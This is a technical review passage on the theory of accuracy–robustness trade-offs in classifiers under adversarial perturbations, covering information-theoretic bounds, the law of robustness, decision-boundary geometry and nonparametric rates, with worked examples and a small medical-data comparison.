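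The theorem explains how a classifier can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a small attack, but it does not determine how small that attack can be. The midpoint classifier for two normal classes reduces 3,072 coordinates to one number, so an attack moves that number at least 55 times as far as random noise of the same length does on average. Yet when the class means are far enough apart, this classifier has almost no robust risk, and no other classifier does better.

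Xie and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the size of the attack only for a random linear compression, which does not depend on where the classes lie and shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of about √(N/M). A trained network can instead keep the directions that separate the classes.

Their experiment tested a defence, not the claim about compression. They turned transcripts from the speech recogniser DeepSpeech back into audio and compared this with the audio DeepSpeech had received, both altered and unaltered. This detected the attacks on all ten recordings, but it also raised some false alarms when DeepSpeech had mistranscribed unaltered recordings.

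The argument can be consistent with Pensia and colleagues' finding that robustness forces compression, because the two use different measures. Xie and colleagues count real numbers, while Lemma 2 limits the amount of information in bits. A single real number can carry any amount of information if its noise is low enough, and adding noise removes information without changing how many numbers there are.

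Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *InfoAT* that, in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, images whose features carried more information about the input needed smaller perturbations to fool the network. But they estimated this information from the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure, so images near the decision boundary would show the same pattern whether or not compression had any effect.

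### A bound for robot policies

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, applies mutual information to vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movement. Let A be the model's action on the unaltered input X, let A* be an expert's action, and let Ã be the model's action on the attacked input X̃ = X + δ. Tai's Theorem 1 states

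I(A*; A) + [ I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ] ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

The first term is the capability score, the information that the model's action gives about the expert's. The bracketed term is the robustness score, the information that the attacked and unattacked actions share minus the information that the action shares with the perturbation. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible actions, which can be achieved by rounding, and requires any randomness in the attacked action to be independent of the other variables.

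The proof bounds capability and robustness separately. Capability is at most H(A*), because an action cannot provide more information about the expert's choice than that choice contains. Robustness is at most I(X; X̃), because processing an input cannot create information, so I(A; Ã) cannot exceed I(X; X̃), and subtracting I(A; δ) cannot raise the score. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

Tai concludes that any change of architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. This does not follow, because reaching one cap does not lower the other. In Tai's Proposition 1, a model reaches both caps at once when the expert's action is the input itself, the model copies its input, and the perturbation is independent of the input.

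The bound is also very loose in practice. For OpenVLA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the robot tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, the right-hand side averaged 3,927 nats at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (a nat is 1.44 bits), while the two scores added up to about 7.8. A version that uses the information left after the image encoder lowers the right-hand side to between 86 and 142 nats, still more than ten times the capability score. Tai found no violation in 308 checks, but because the inequality is proved, these checks test only the estimates.

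The robustness score also measures dependence between the original and attacked outputs, not their agreement. If the Bayes classifier in the task with alternating labels continues the pattern beyond 1, and the attacker always adds ε, every output flips and robust accuracy is zero. Yet the score is 1 bit, the highest possible for two labels, because the attacked output still determines the original one and a constant perturbation carries no information.

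Tai's measurements show a similar mismatch. On one group of tasks, with six attempts at each budget, raising the budget from 2/255 to 16/255 increased the estimated robustness score from 1.26 to 1.46 nats, but the share of tasks completed fell from 83 per cent to zero. Applying Fano's inequality to the theorem does not give a limit on accuracy, because the theorem allows a capability score of H(A*), which is enough to identify the expert's action every time.

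## Classifiers too simple to be both accurate and robust

Some trade-offs come from a limited function class, such as linear classifiers or networks of a given size, rather than from the data.

### Accurate classifiers with many inputs near the boundary

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, starts from a simple idea: if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, robustness costs accuracy. A classifier is smooth in this sense if few inputs lie near its decision boundary. Let N_ε(f) be the probability that some allowed perturbation of an input changes the output of f, and let Y′ be a second label drawn independently for the same input. Bahmani's Proposition 2 states

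R_std(f) + R_rob(f, ε) ≥ max{ N_ε(f), Pr(Y′ ≠ Y) }

The first term covers inputs near the boundary. If a perturbation changes the output at x, the old and new outputs cannot both equal y, so f is wrong either on the unaltered input or under attack. The second term covers label noise. If Y and Y′ differ, f(x) can match at most one of them, so the error rates on Y and Y′ add up to at least Pr(Y′ ≠ Y). Both rates equal R_std(f), and R_rob(f, ε) is at least as large.

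Both terms are weak. An input near the boundary always counts as an error under attack, because the attacker can either move it across the boundary or leave it unchanged. Robust risk alone is therefore at least N_ε(f), and adding the standard risk to the left-hand side only loosens the bound. The noise term never exceeds twice the Bayes risk, which is already a lower bound on the sum of the two risks. For two equally large normal classes with means ±1, variance 1 and ε = 0.5, the two terms for the midpoint classifier are 24.2 and 22.5 per cent, while its risks add up to 46.7 per cent. In the task with alternating labels, both terms are zero for the constant classifier, although its risks add up to 1.

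The inequality is useful only with a proof that every accurate member of the class has a large N_ε(f). Bahmani gives such an argument for regression, where the predictor outputs a number. Suppose the true value is a weighted sum of uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the weight vector has length 10. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the most accurate prediction by 5, five times the standard deviation of the noise. Shrinking the weight vector to length 2 reduces the shift to 1 but raises the average squared error from 1 to 65.

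Bahmani concludes that no predictor is guaranteed to tolerate an ℓ∞ attack with a budget much above 1/√d. That threshold is right only when the weights are spread over many inputs. For a weight vector θ, Bahmani takes the ratio of ‖θ‖₂² to ‖θ‖₁² to be at most 1/d, but the ratio is 1 when θ has a single nonzero entry.

### A task that defeats linear classifiers

Nakkiran constructed a task in which only the function class can prevent a classifier from being both accurate and robust. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each of the d input coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2.

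With d = 40,000, the sum of the coordinates has mean 800y and standard deviation 200, so its sign gives the right label 99.997 per cent of the time. The attacker can shift the sum by 20,000, which almost always reverses its sign. Random noise of up to 1/2 in every coordinate does almost no harm, because it mostly cancels in the sum.

A classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 undoes the attack, because no coordinate can move more than halfway towards the other value. Its standard and robust accuracy are both 99.997 per cent. The coordinates resemble the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, but those features have overlapping normal distributions, so rounding cannot recover their original values.

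No linear classifier has a robust accuracy above 68 per cent. The best attack on a classifier that outputs the sign of w·x lowers the score for the true label by half the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier is still correct after this attack only if A, the original score for the true label divided by that sum, exceeds 1/2. A lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean of at most 0.02, so 1 + A is never negative and has a mean of at most 1.02. By Markov's inequality, 1 + A exceeds 1.5 with a probability of at most 1.02/1.5, or 68 per cent.

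Nakkiran's Theorem 2 describes the trade-off among linear classifiers that give each coordinate a weight of 0 or 1. Suppose such a classifier uses k coordinates. It survives the attack only if their average agreement with the label exceeds ε, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives this a probability of at most exp(−k(ε − 0.02)²/2). It certainly errs without an attack if all k coordinates are wrong, so its standard risk is at least 0.49^k. Eliminating k gives

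R_rob(f, ε) + R_std(f)^γ ≥ 1, where γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49))

For ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16. (Nakkiran writes 0.01 where the mean of a coordinate is 0.02, which makes γ slightly too large.) A classifier with 1 per cent standard risk then has at most 48 per cent robust accuracy. The actual trade-off is much steeper, because a majority of wrong coordinates is enough for an error and is far more likely than k wrong ones:

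| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 coordinate | 51% | 51% |
| 9 coordinates | 52.5% | 10% |
| 101 coordinates | 58% | below 0.001% |
| All 40,000 coordinates | 99.997% | practically 0 |
| All 40,000 coordinates, rounded first | 99.997% | 99.997% |

Someone who tested only the first four classifiers would find a severe trade-off and might attribute it to the data. For classes without such a restriction, Morris and colleagues prove limits on how far robustness can move the boundary.

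### An easy but fragile feature beside a hard rule

Rounding adds little to a linear classifier, and a modest neural network can do it. In Nakkiran's second construction, the gap in complexity is exponential. The input contains a string z of m random bits, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that no program running in less than exponential time can predict noticeably better than guessing. The input also contains one extra coordinate, equal to ε if g(z) = 1 and to 0 if g(z) = 0. Reading this coordinate gives perfect standard accuracy, but an attacker with budget ε can erase it. A classifier must then compute g from the bits, which remain readable as long as ε is below 1/2. A classifier that does so has zero robust risk, but every fast classifier has a robust risk close to 1/2.

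Nakkiran concedes that such a g is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would be more realistic. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output the larger of zero and their input. They place points on a regular grid in d − 1 of the d dimensions, with neighbours at least 2s apart, and give each point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other.

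A flat boundary where the last coordinate equals 1/2 separates the classes perfectly, and a learner can efficiently find a nearly perfect linear classifier from a number of examples proportional to d. But even a tiny attack can move the last coordinate to 1/2, so a robust classifier has to determine each grid point's label from its position in the grid. There are (1/2s)^(d−1) grid points, up to rounding, and a network with few parameters can realise only a small fraction of the possible labellings. So for some labelling, every network with fewer than about (1/2s)^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust risk above a fixed positive constant. This holds for any attack budget below s, however small. At these budgets the classes remain separated, so a classifier with zero robust risk exists.

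Taken literally, the bound comes to about 10¹³⁰ parameters for images of 784 pixels and a gap of 0.1 between classes. Robustly fitting a finite training set takes far fewer parameters. Li and colleagues show that about nd, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for n separated examples. They conjecture that this difference explains why adversarially trained networks are much more robust on training images than on new ones.

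The conjecture depends on how irregular real labels are. The theorem requires labels that vary arbitrarily from one grid point to the next, but similar photographs usually show the same object. Images may also vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If the data lie on a curved surface with k dimensions, Li and colleagues' lower bound becomes a constant times (2s√(d/k))^(−k/2). They cite evidence that handwritten digits need only about ten dimensions. With k = 10, d = 784 and a gap of 0.1, that expression is less than 2, so the bound does not rule out any network of practical size.

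In a third version of this design, the robust rule is easy to apply but hard to find. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) describes two classes that differ only within a secret subspace of a high-dimensional space. In all other directions, both classes have the same normal distribution. Along each secret direction, the classes occupy interleaved sets of values, but both match the normal distribution in their first several moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on). The small gaps along many secret directions add up to a large distance between the classes, so someone who knows the subspace can classify robustly.

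Their proof covers algorithms that learn through statistical queries, each of which returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent and most other common methods can work this way. Because the moments match, a query reveals almost nothing unless it aligns with the secret subspace, and an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find the subspace. In principle, a learner could still find a robust classifier from a number of examples proportional to d, for instance by trying every candidate subspace. Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary classification easy by adding one coordinate that reveals the label but that a small attack can erase. An efficient statistical-query learner can then be almost perfectly accurate, but under attack it does little better than chance.

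The proof does not cover methods that depend on individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, although Bubeck and colleagues expect these to fail too. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced the restriction to statistical queries with a standard cryptographic assumption. Neither result shows that the labels of photographs are hidden in this way, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether such hardness occurs in natural distributions.

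### The law of robustness

The constructions above involve no label noise and require a classifier to do well on new inputs. Researchers have also studied how large a model must be to fit noisy training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the largest ratio of a change in the output of f to the ℓ2 length of the input change that causes it.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n examples with d-dimensional inputs and numerical labels between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise with average variance σ² > 0, so even the true function has an average squared error of σ². The model has p parameters of moderate size, and its output changes smoothly with them. With high probability, every function f in the class then satisfies

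if the training error of f is at most σ² − κ, then Lip(f) ≥ C · (κ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, where C depends on the input distribution. A training error below σ² means that f has fitted some of the noise.

The theorem requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, or to come from a mixture of a moderate number of distributions that do. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

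Pr( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

Normal distributions with variance 1/d in each coordinate and uniform distributions on a sphere have this property. When c = 1 and d = 3,072, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by at least 0.1 on fewer than one in two million inputs.

The proof bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of −1 and +1. A smooth function stays close to its average on most inputs, so it cannot be near −1 on a substantial share of them and near +1 on another. At least one of these two sets of inputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so the probability that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves like a collection of about e^p functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so one of them can be expected to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

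For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound gives:

| Parameters p | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per example) | 28 |
| 6 million | 2.8 |
| 47 million (nd) | 1 |

Fitting n training examples in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit. When inputs lie on a sphere, training examples are nearly always at least 1 apart, so a function can store each example and put a smooth bump of the right height around it. This function fits the training data perfectly but outputs zero at almost every new input, because new inputs lie far from the bumps. The law therefore concerns smooth fitting and not accuracy on new data.

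A large Lipschitz constant does not imply a high robust risk either, because it means only that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a fitted function can be almost flat at nearly all inputs. They also note that the law's conclusion does not follow if training stops once the error reaches σ², because the model then need not fit any noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent when networks reached some 200,000 parameters, and rose to about 95 per cent at 3 million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between 1 and 10 million, which is roughly the right range. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robust networks of the time had.

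They call this comparison highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would make nd only about 560 million. Robust networks had already reached that size.

The factor of d also depends on isoperimetry. Inputs with independent Laplace coordinates, whose tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution, do not satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves that the same bound holds for such inputs as long as p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For much larger models the guarantee weakens to about n√d/p, and the paper constructs an example in which this weaker bound is tight. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 may then take only about n√d parameters, or 1.7 million in the MNIST example instead of 47 million.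 *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) assumes nothing about the input distribution except that it is bounded, and obtains a bound of order √(n/p), which does not depend on d.

A large model is not necessarily smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which are networks where only the last layer is trained. By the measure of sensitivity used in that work, these models stay fragile however many parameters they have.

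### Extending the law to classifiers

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, which is the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point that receives a different label. The Lipschitz constant does not suit classifiers because their output jumps from one label to another. Measuring the smoothness of the underlying score doesn't help either, since dividing the score by 1,000 makes it smoother without moving the decision boundary.

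Their Corollary 6 covers a finite class of classifiers, with p now standing for the logarithm of the number of classifiers and at least as large as n. It also assumes isoperimetry and some regularity of the regions. Let R* be the lowest standard risk in the class. If a classifier's error rate on the training set is at most R* − κ, then with high probability its class stability is at most about

(1/κ) · √(p/(nd))

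up to constants and a term of order 1/√d that does not depend on p. With p close to n, the average distance to the boundary is thus at most of order 1/√d, for inputs whose typical length is about 1. von Berg and colleagues conclude that fitting the data with high stability takes about nd parameters.

But more parameters may not make a useful classifier more stable. If the inputs have a normal distribution with variance 1/d in each coordinate, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the class stability of a classifier of any size that outputs each label half the time to 0.8/√d. A flat boundary through the centre attains this value. A classifier can have a stability far above 1/√d here only if it gives nearly every new input the same label, much as the function made of bumps does. The conclusion about nd parameters is more relevant when each class forms its own cluster, because a classifier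 can then output both labels often and still keep its boundary far from most inputs. Von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends to such mixtures.

For infinite classes, such as neural networks with continuous weights, the corresponding law uses a stricter measure called normalized co-stability, which is the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. The score must reach zero for the label to change, so this ratio is at most the average distance to the boundary. Rescaling the score doesn't change the ratio. The law has the same dependence on p/(nd), up to logarithmic factors.

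Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 128 to 2,048 units per layer. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the training set. To estimate class stability, they attacked each image with increasingly large perturbations until the predicted label changed. Stability and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose units switch abruptly between two values, a case the theorem for infinite classes does not cover.

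These results support a link between size and stability, but they do not test the predicted threshold. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million when d counts pixel values, while the widest eight-layer network had about 36 million parameters. Von Berg and colleagues expect stability to level off as networks approach the Bayes classifier, whose stability is finite. But the fully connected networks classified only about 50 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they were at most approaching the best classifier that such networks can represent.

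## Decision-boundary geometry and the size of the loss

In Nakkiran's example, robust linear classifiers lose accuracy because no linear classifier is both robust and highly accurate. Even when any classifier is allowed, robustness can reduce accuracy, since the most robust boundary usually differs from the Bayes boundary. For a small perturbation budget, the loss depends on how far apart the two boundaries are and how evenly the labels are split in the region between them.

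### Robust risk as a penalty on boundary length

Let A be the set of inputs to which a classifier f gives the label +1. The boundary error is the total probability of two thin strips. One contains inputs labelled −1 that lie outside A but within ε of it, and the other contains inputs labelled +1 that lie inside A but within ε of its edge. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, divide this probability by ε and call the result a nonlocal perimeter, Per_ε(f). Robust risk then becomes

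R_rob(f, ε) = R_std(f) + ε · Per_ε(f)

Minimising robust risk is therefore the same as minimising standard risk plus a penalty on the boundary. Each strip has width ε, so for a small budget the penalty is about ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by input density. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved that Per_ε approaches this weighted length as ε shrinks, if the inputs in each class have a continuous density. For two equally large normal classes with means ±1 and variance 1, the boundary is the single point 0, where the input density is 0.242. For a budget of 0.1, the estimated boundary error is therefore about 2.4 per cent, and the exact figure is 2.5 per cent.

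The penalty favours boundaries that are short and pass through regions with few inputs. For example, when Gaussian classes differ in size, it shifts the threshold towards the smaller class, where inputs are rarer. If several classifiers tie for the lowest standard risk, Bungert and Stinson showed that, under regularity conditions, optimal robust classifiers approach one with the shortest weighted boundary as the attack budget shrinks to zero. In this limit, robustness only determines which of the tied classifiers is selected, without reducing accuracy. Bungert and colleagues also proved that, for ℓ2 attacks, there is always an optimal robust classifier with a smooth boundary, even when the Bayes boundary is jagged.

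### How far the boundary moves

Moving the boundary away from the Bayes boundary raises standard risk only slightly at first, because the labels there are almost evenly split. Morris and colleagues illustrate the balance with a disc of radius 1 inside which the Bayes classifier outputs +1. In their simplified version, the densities of the two labels differ by the distance from the edge, and every part of the boundary has the same weight. Shrinking the radius by a small amount t raises standard risk by about πt² and lowers the penalty by 2πεt. The sum of standard risk and penalty is smallest at t = ε.

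The boundary moves much further at a corner than it does for the disc. Rounding off a right-angled corner with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)r and raises standard risk by only about 0.019r³, because the area cut off is small and its labels are nearly balanced. The best radius is about 2.7√ε, which moves the boundary back from the tip by about 1.1√ε. With ε = 0.01, the boundary moves 0.11 at the corner, compared with 0.01 for the disc.

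Theorem 2.3 of Morris and colleagues shows that these examples are typical. The optimal robust boundary stays within a constant times ε of a smooth Bayes boundary, and within a constant times √ε of one with corners. The theorem covers any bounded region and any norm, although "smooth" means something different for some norms, and certain polygons count as smooth against an ℓ∞ attacker. The theorem assumes that inputs occur everywhere and that the densities of the two labels are continuous and change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary. It also assumes that the difference between these densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary, which rules out wide zones where the labels are almost evenly split.

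Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, had already proved that the two boundaries converge and, under additional assumptions, that the distance between them is at most of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this bound is 0.68, while the newer theorem gives 0.1 with corners and 0.01 without. The constant in the newer bound grows with the dimension, typically in proportion to d for a smooth boundary, so for images with thousands of pixels the bound is informative only at very small budgets.

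### Why the boundary cannot move further

The proof removes a ball from the region where the classifier outputs +1 and checks whether robust risk falls. Suppose that an optimal robust classifier outputs +1 at some point well inside the region where −1 is more probable, and let D be the greatest distance of such a point from the Bayes boundary. If the output is changed to −1 in a ball of radius r near that point, and in a margin of width ε around the ball, then inputs in the ball whose true label is −1 are safe from attack. Inputs whose true label is +1 may become errors only if they lie in the ball or within 2ε of it.

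The larger ball has ((r + 2ε)/r)^d times the volume of the smaller one, or about 1 + 2dε/r times. The change therefore lowers robust risk if the density of −1 exceeds that of +1 by more than an amount of order dε/r. No change can lower the robust risk of an optimal classifier, so the excess is at most of order dε/r.

By assumption, the difference between the densities is at least proportional to D near the chosen point. When the Bayes boundary has corners, the ball's radius may have to be as small as about D/2 for the ball to stay on one side of the boundary. Removing the ball then helps once D exceeds an amount of order dε/D, so D can be at most of order √(dε). A smooth Bayes boundary leaves room for a ball of fixed size that lies entirely at least about D away from it. Removing that ball helps once D exceeds an amount of order dε.

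### From distance to lost accuracy

Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the robust and Bayes decision boundaries but do not convert it into standard risk. The excess standard risk over the Bayes classifier is the integral of the difference between the two label densities over all inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. Suppose these inputs all lie within t of the Bayes boundary and the probability of the label +1 crosses 1/2 linearly there. The volume of the region and the density difference are then each at most proportional to t, so the excess standard risk is at most of order t². The loss is therefore at most of order ε² for a smooth boundary, where t is of order ε, and at most of order ε for one with corners, where t is of order √ε. A single corner in the plane gives a smaller loss, of order ε^(3/2), because only a small part of the boundary near the tip moves as far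 as √ε.

In the Gaussian example with classes of 20 and 80 per cent, a budget of 0.5 lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A budget of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.045 points, and a budget of 0.05 lowers it by 0.010 points.

The gain in robustness is equally small. In the disc example, moving the boundary by ε raises standard risk by about πε² and lowers robust risk by the same amount, while the boundary error is about 2πε. When ε is small, an attack therefore increases the error of the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust classifier by nearly the same amount.

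These results apply to a fixed distribution as the budget shrinks, so they are compatible with the large losses in earlier examples. In the task with alternating labels, the pieces are only as wide as the budget, and in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the budget is at least as large as the mean of each weak feature.

Morris and colleagues also prove the same distances for a classifier that minimises robust error on n training examples, provided n is large enough. Up to constants and logarithms, n must exceed ε^(−3d/2) when the boundary has corners, and slightly more than ε^(−2d) when it is smooth. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this means 10¹⁵ examples with corners and more than 10²⁰ without. Morris and colleagues attribute part of this requirement to their proof and hope that about ε^(−d), or 10¹⁰, is enough in the smooth case. This version of the theorem also assumes that both labels occur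 everywhere in the region, so it does not cover separated classes.

### Standard errors and exposed inputs

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study risk directly and allow less regular distributions. Their inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]^d, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. They compare both risks with the Bayes risk:

E_std(f) = R_std(f) − R_std(f_Bayes)

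E_rob(f) = R_rob(f, ε) − R_std(f_Bayes)

Let N_ε(f) be, as in Bahmani's inequality, the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the output of f. Their Theorem 2.1 states that for every classifier and distribution

½ · [E_std(f) + N_ε(f)] ≤ E_rob(f) ≤ E_std(f) + N_ε(f)

The proof proceeds one input x at a time. Let p(x) be the probability of the label +1 at x, and let Δ(x) = |p(x) − 1/2|. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability 1/2 − Δ(x).

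If no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's output at x, then x contributes equally to E_std and E_rob and adds nothing to N_ε.

If some perturbation changes the output, the attacker can always cause an error, whichever label occurs. The contribution to E_rob is then 1 − (1/2 − Δ) = 1/2 + Δ. The contribution to E_std + N_ε is 1 if f agrees with the Bayes classifier at x, and 1 + 2Δ if it does not. Since Δ lies between 0 and 1/2, 1/2 + Δ is at least half of the contribution to E_std + N_ε and no larger than it in both cases. Averaging over all inputs proves the theorem.

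The boundary error in the exact identity counts only correctly classified inputs, so it depends on the labels. N_ε depends only on where the inputs and the boundary lie, so Zhang, Peng and Yang can treat the geometry separately from the errors in estimating p(x). Using N_ε leaves the bounds a factor of two apart, which does not affect rates.

### Erasing or keeping a small pocket

Suppose the Bayes label in a narrow interval differs from the label on both sides. A classifier can assign the Bayes label in the interval, which exposes inputs near its edges to attack, or it can give the interval the surrounding label.

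The standard risk added by erasing a pocket depends on how quickly p(x) can change. Zhang, Peng and Yang measure this with a smoothness exponent β. When β is at most 1, moving an input by t along a coordinate changes p(x) by at most a constant times t^β. In a pocket of width h, p(x) can then differ from 1/2 by about h^β, so erasing the pocket adds about h^(β+1) to the standard risk. Keeping it leaves inputs with a total probability of order ε open to attack. It is therefore better to erase pockets narrower than about ε^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, that width is about 0.1, or ten times ε.

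A second exponent, α, limits the number of pockets. The share of inputs with Δ(x) ≤ t is at most a constant times t^α, so a larger α means fewer inputs with nearly balanced labels. Pockets of width h can therefore have a total width of at most about h^(αβ), which allows about h^(αβ − 1) of them. When αβ < 1, this number grows as the pockets shrink. At the width where erasing and keeping cost the same, the total cost is of order

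ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

In the worst case, no classifier can avoid this loss, even if the distribution is fully known. When αβ > 1, the unavoidable loss is only of order ε. When αβ = 1, it is also of order ε, with an extra logarithmic factor if β > 1.

Learning from n examples adds a term of order n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), the usual rate without an attacker. If p(x) is smoother along some coordinates than others, this term depends on the harmonic mean of the coordinates' smoothness exponents, while the loss from the attack depends only on the exponent of the roughest coordinate. Greater smoothness along the other coordinates can therefore speed up learning without reducing the order of the loss from the attack.

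To reach the best rate, Zhang, Peng and Yang divide the cube into boxes, fit a polynomial to the labels in each box, and output +1 where the fitted value is at least 1/2. The best box width is about n^(−1/(2β+d)) when there is no attacker. An attacker adds the requirement that the width be at least about ε^(1/(β+1)), because pockets narrower than this are better erased, and wider boxes blur small pockets by smoothing the fit.

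### The trade-off curve

How robust can a classifier be if its excess standard risk may not exceed an allowance s? Theorem 5.1 of Zhang, Peng and Yang answers this up to constants, for β ≤ 1, αβ < 1 and an allowance large enough for some method to meet it. The lowest worst-case value of E_rob is the usual learning term plus a term for the attack:

| Allowance s | Attack term | Attack term for β = 1, α = 1/2 |
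|---|---|---|
| Up to ε^(β(1+α)) | ε^(αβ) | ε^(1/2), for s up to ε^(3/2) |
| Between the two limits | ε · s^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) | ε · s^(−1/3) |
| Above ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | ε^(3/4), for s above ε^(3/4) |

A small allowance forces the classifier to keep even pockets narrower than ε. The attacker can already reach across such pockets, so reducing the allowance further exposes no more inputs. In the middle range, each increase lets the classifier erase wider pockets. With a large allowance, it can erase every pocket worth erasing, so a further increase brings no benefit.

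For example, let d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2). The best possible excess standard risk is of order n^(−1/2). If the classifier must reach that order, the middle row applies and its robust excess risk is of order n^(−1/2) · n^(1/6), or n^(−1/3). Without this requirement, the robust excess risk can fall to order ε^(3/4), or n^(−3/8), but the allowance must then also be of order n^(−3/8). With a million examples the budget is 0.001, and ignoring constants the two choices are:

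| Aim | Excess standard risk | Robust excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard rate | n^(−1/2) = 0.001 | n^(−1/3) = 0.010 |
| Best robust rate | n^(−3/8) = 0.0056 | n^(−3/8) = 0.0056 |

Requiring the best standard rate raises the robust excess risk by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 at this example's sample size of n = 10⁶ and would reach 10 at n = 10²⁴. The conflict in this example also requires an attack budget well above n^(−2/3), or 0.0001. Below that, the error from limited data is larger than the error the attack adds.

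This result and that of Morris and colleagues both imply that the loss of standard accuracy vanishes as the budget ε shrinks, though Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed. Zhang, Peng and Yang add that when n also grows, a single method may be unable to reduce both excess risks at their best rates. They consider the worst distribution for each ε, and the pockets in that distribution become narrower and more numerous as ε shrinks.

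The assumptions of Morris and colleagues exclude such a sequence. Near the boundary, they correspond roughly to β = 1 and α = 1, which gives αβ = 1, just outside the range of the trade-off theorem. The number of pockets then no longer grows as they shrink, and keeping them causes a loss of only order ε. Rates can conflict only if p(x) is rougher than this or stays close to 1/2 over a larger share of inputs.

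### Simulations and medical data

In practice, nobody knows α and β, so Zhang, Peng and Yang choose the box widths by measuring robust error on held-out examples. They combine the classifiers from several random splits by majority vote. They call this method ALPHA.

One simulation with 400 examples compared box widths chosen for robust accuracy with widths chosen for standard accuracy. As the budget grew to 0.08, the advantage in robust risk of the widths chosen for robust accuracy increased, while their standard risk rose only modestly. The share of exposed inputs rose sharply with the widths chosen for standard accuracy.

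Another simulation, with 3,000 examples, reproduced the shape of the trade-off curve. As the allowance grew, the lowest robust excess risk among a library of fitted classifiers stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, then levelled off. This supports the idea of erasing pockets but does not test the exponents, because p(x) was a smooth function with only two pockets, each about 0.10 wide. Erasing one lowers standard accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and erasing the other lowers it by 3.2. Even at the smallest budget tested, 0.02, keeping either pocket exposes about 8 per cent of inputs, so the classifier should erase each one as soon as the allowance permits.

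They also applied ALPHA to 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant, using three measurements of cell nuclei rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. All methods trained with a budget of 0.08. The table gives test error averaged over 17 budgets from 0 to 0.08 and 100 random splits:

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% |
| Adversarial training of a neural network | 6.79% |
| TRADES | 7.01% |
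| Nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning | 8.92% |
| Robust one-nearest-neighbour rule | 9.61% |

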